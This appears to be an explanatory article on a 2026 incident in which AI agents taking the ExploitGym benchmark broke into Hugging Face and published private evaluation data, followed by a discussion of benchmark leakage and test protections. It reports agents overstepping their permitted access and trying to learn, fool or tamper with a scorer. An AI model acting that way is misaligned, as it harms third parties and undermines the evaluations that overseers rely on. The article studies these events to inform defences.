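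The correction matters because a dataset's name is metadata that its owner chooses freely, and a dataset called "solutions" may contain wrong answers or none. Hugging Face has not claimed that every file was a verified answer key. The agents also read some records of searches on its dataset server, which Hugging Face counts separately as operational metadata.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, reports that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset. This could do more lasting harm to a test than the original intrusion, because a crawler can collect a public copy and developers may then train future models on it.

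### Seeking answers or studying the scorer

Both companies first explained the intrusion as cheating. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's July statement described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another research group, and reached a different conclusion. It judged that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer (the program that marks the answers) worked, not to steal answer keys. In METR's account, the attack grew out of the agents' joint projects to find a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer.

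OpenAI's August report supports much of this. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag from the benchmark's public code. But they had read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent found the flag through the intended weakness, so they believed the flag alone would not be enough. The report still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if "solution" can mean more than the flag. An agent that has the flag but hasn't found the intended weakness could use a worked solution, which explains the weakness, or the scorer's code, which shows how strictly the test checks for it. Both might be in a benchmark's files. METR's account of the agents' aim is probably more reliable, because METR studied how they planned the attack among themselves, while Hugging Face had to infer their aim mostly from records of their actions.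 The 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and Dubach cautions that a reasonable interpretation of their actions does not prove they had a human-like motive.

The owner of a test has to guard the dataset if agents are looking for answers, and the scoring program too if they want to know how the scorer works. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would classify the scoring program under validation criteria. But publishing the program lets other researchers find mistakes in it and reproduce its results.

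In this case, neither the solutions nor the scorer's code would have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI was using its own version of the scorer, which didn't check how an agent had found the flag. Agents that had worked out the flag from public code had presumably already done enough to pass, days before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Why answer keys are sensitive labels

A leak does more harm to a test's answer key than to most training labels. The bank can still train on its labelled e-mails after a thief has copied them, but once a model has learned the answers to the bank's test, its score on that test partly measures memorization.

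Suppose a model can solve a share p of the problems by itself. A share L of the problems was in its training data, and for those it can't solve, it recalls the answer with probability r. If the leak affected easy and hard problems equally, its expected score is

score = p + L · r · (1 − p)

A model that can solve 40% of a test's problems will score 58% if it was trained on half of the problems and recalls 60% of the answers in that half that it would otherwise miss. A better model that can solve 50% and has never seen the test will score 50%, so the test ranks the worse model higher. Leaks help weak models most, because strong models have fewer answers left to gain. The same leak would raise the score of a model that can solve 90% of the problems by only three points.

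A developer who suspects a leak can't simply subtract its effect, because neither L nor r is easy to measure. Searching the training data for the exact questions misses translations and paraphrases, and membership inference and failed extraction attempts can't reliably show whether the model trained on a particular answer.

Answers usually get into training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, has 500 problems based on real bugs in open-source software. The bug reports and repairs are public, so a developer who collects code from the web can easily collect both the questions and the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its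 value as a measure of coding ability, both for this reason and because many of the problems it audited had faulty tests.

An agent can also look up answers during a test, even if its model never trained on them. This was the risk with ExploitGym, introduced in a paper that Willison (2026) dates to 11 May 2026, only two months before the intrusion.

Leaked answers are a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers use the scores to choose safeguards. An agent that passes ExploitGym with a copied flag hasn't shown that it can exploit the software in the task. But if it broke into another company to get help, it is clearly capable of serious attacks, which the score doesn't reflect.

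### Ways to protect a test

The owner of a test can withhold the answers, or the whole test, and mark submissions on its own servers. This is the strongest of the usual protections as long as the withheld material stays secret, but an intruder can steal the answer key or a careless employee can leak it. Outsiders also can't check a withheld key for mistakes. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the test's owner has to send the questions there, so the developer can record them and have people work out the answers.

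Each score the owner reports also reveals a little about the withheld answer key. Suppose a developer submits fifty versions of a model to a test with 200 questions, and each version has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best version will typically score about 58% by luck. If the developer publishes only that score, it looks like progress. The owner can limit how often anyone may submit, but large developers can get around the limit by using several accounts.

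Encrypting the test files is an easy way to keep the questions from getting into training text by accident, because a crawler that downloads an encrypted file won't normally decrypt it. Researchers still have to be able to use the test, so the owner often publishes the password beside the file. Anyone who wants the answers can then decrypt them, including an agent that can read and follow the instructions. A single user can also undo the protection by posting a decrypted copy.

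Owners can instead put a marker string, a long random sequence that should appear nowhere else, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the string, and if it supplies the rest, it almost certainly trained on a document with the marker. However, the marker doesn't prevent anyone from reading the data, and it keeps the data out of training only if developers choose to filter. It is also lost when somebody copies a single question into a blog post or a text-extraction tool discards the line it was on. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on copies without the marker.

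If a test uses fresh questions, nobody has to keep the old ones secret. When the test's owner writes them after a model has finished training, the model can't have memorised the answers, although a new question may closely resemble an old one. Good questions are expensive to write, so fresh sets tend to be small. On 100 new questions, a model that can solve half of such problems could easily score from 40% to 60%, so a fall from 58% on the old test to 50% on the new one might be chance. The new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, so it is difficult to compare this year's models with last year's. Once the owner publishes the questions and answers, developers can train on them and agents can look them up, so the owner has to keep writing more.
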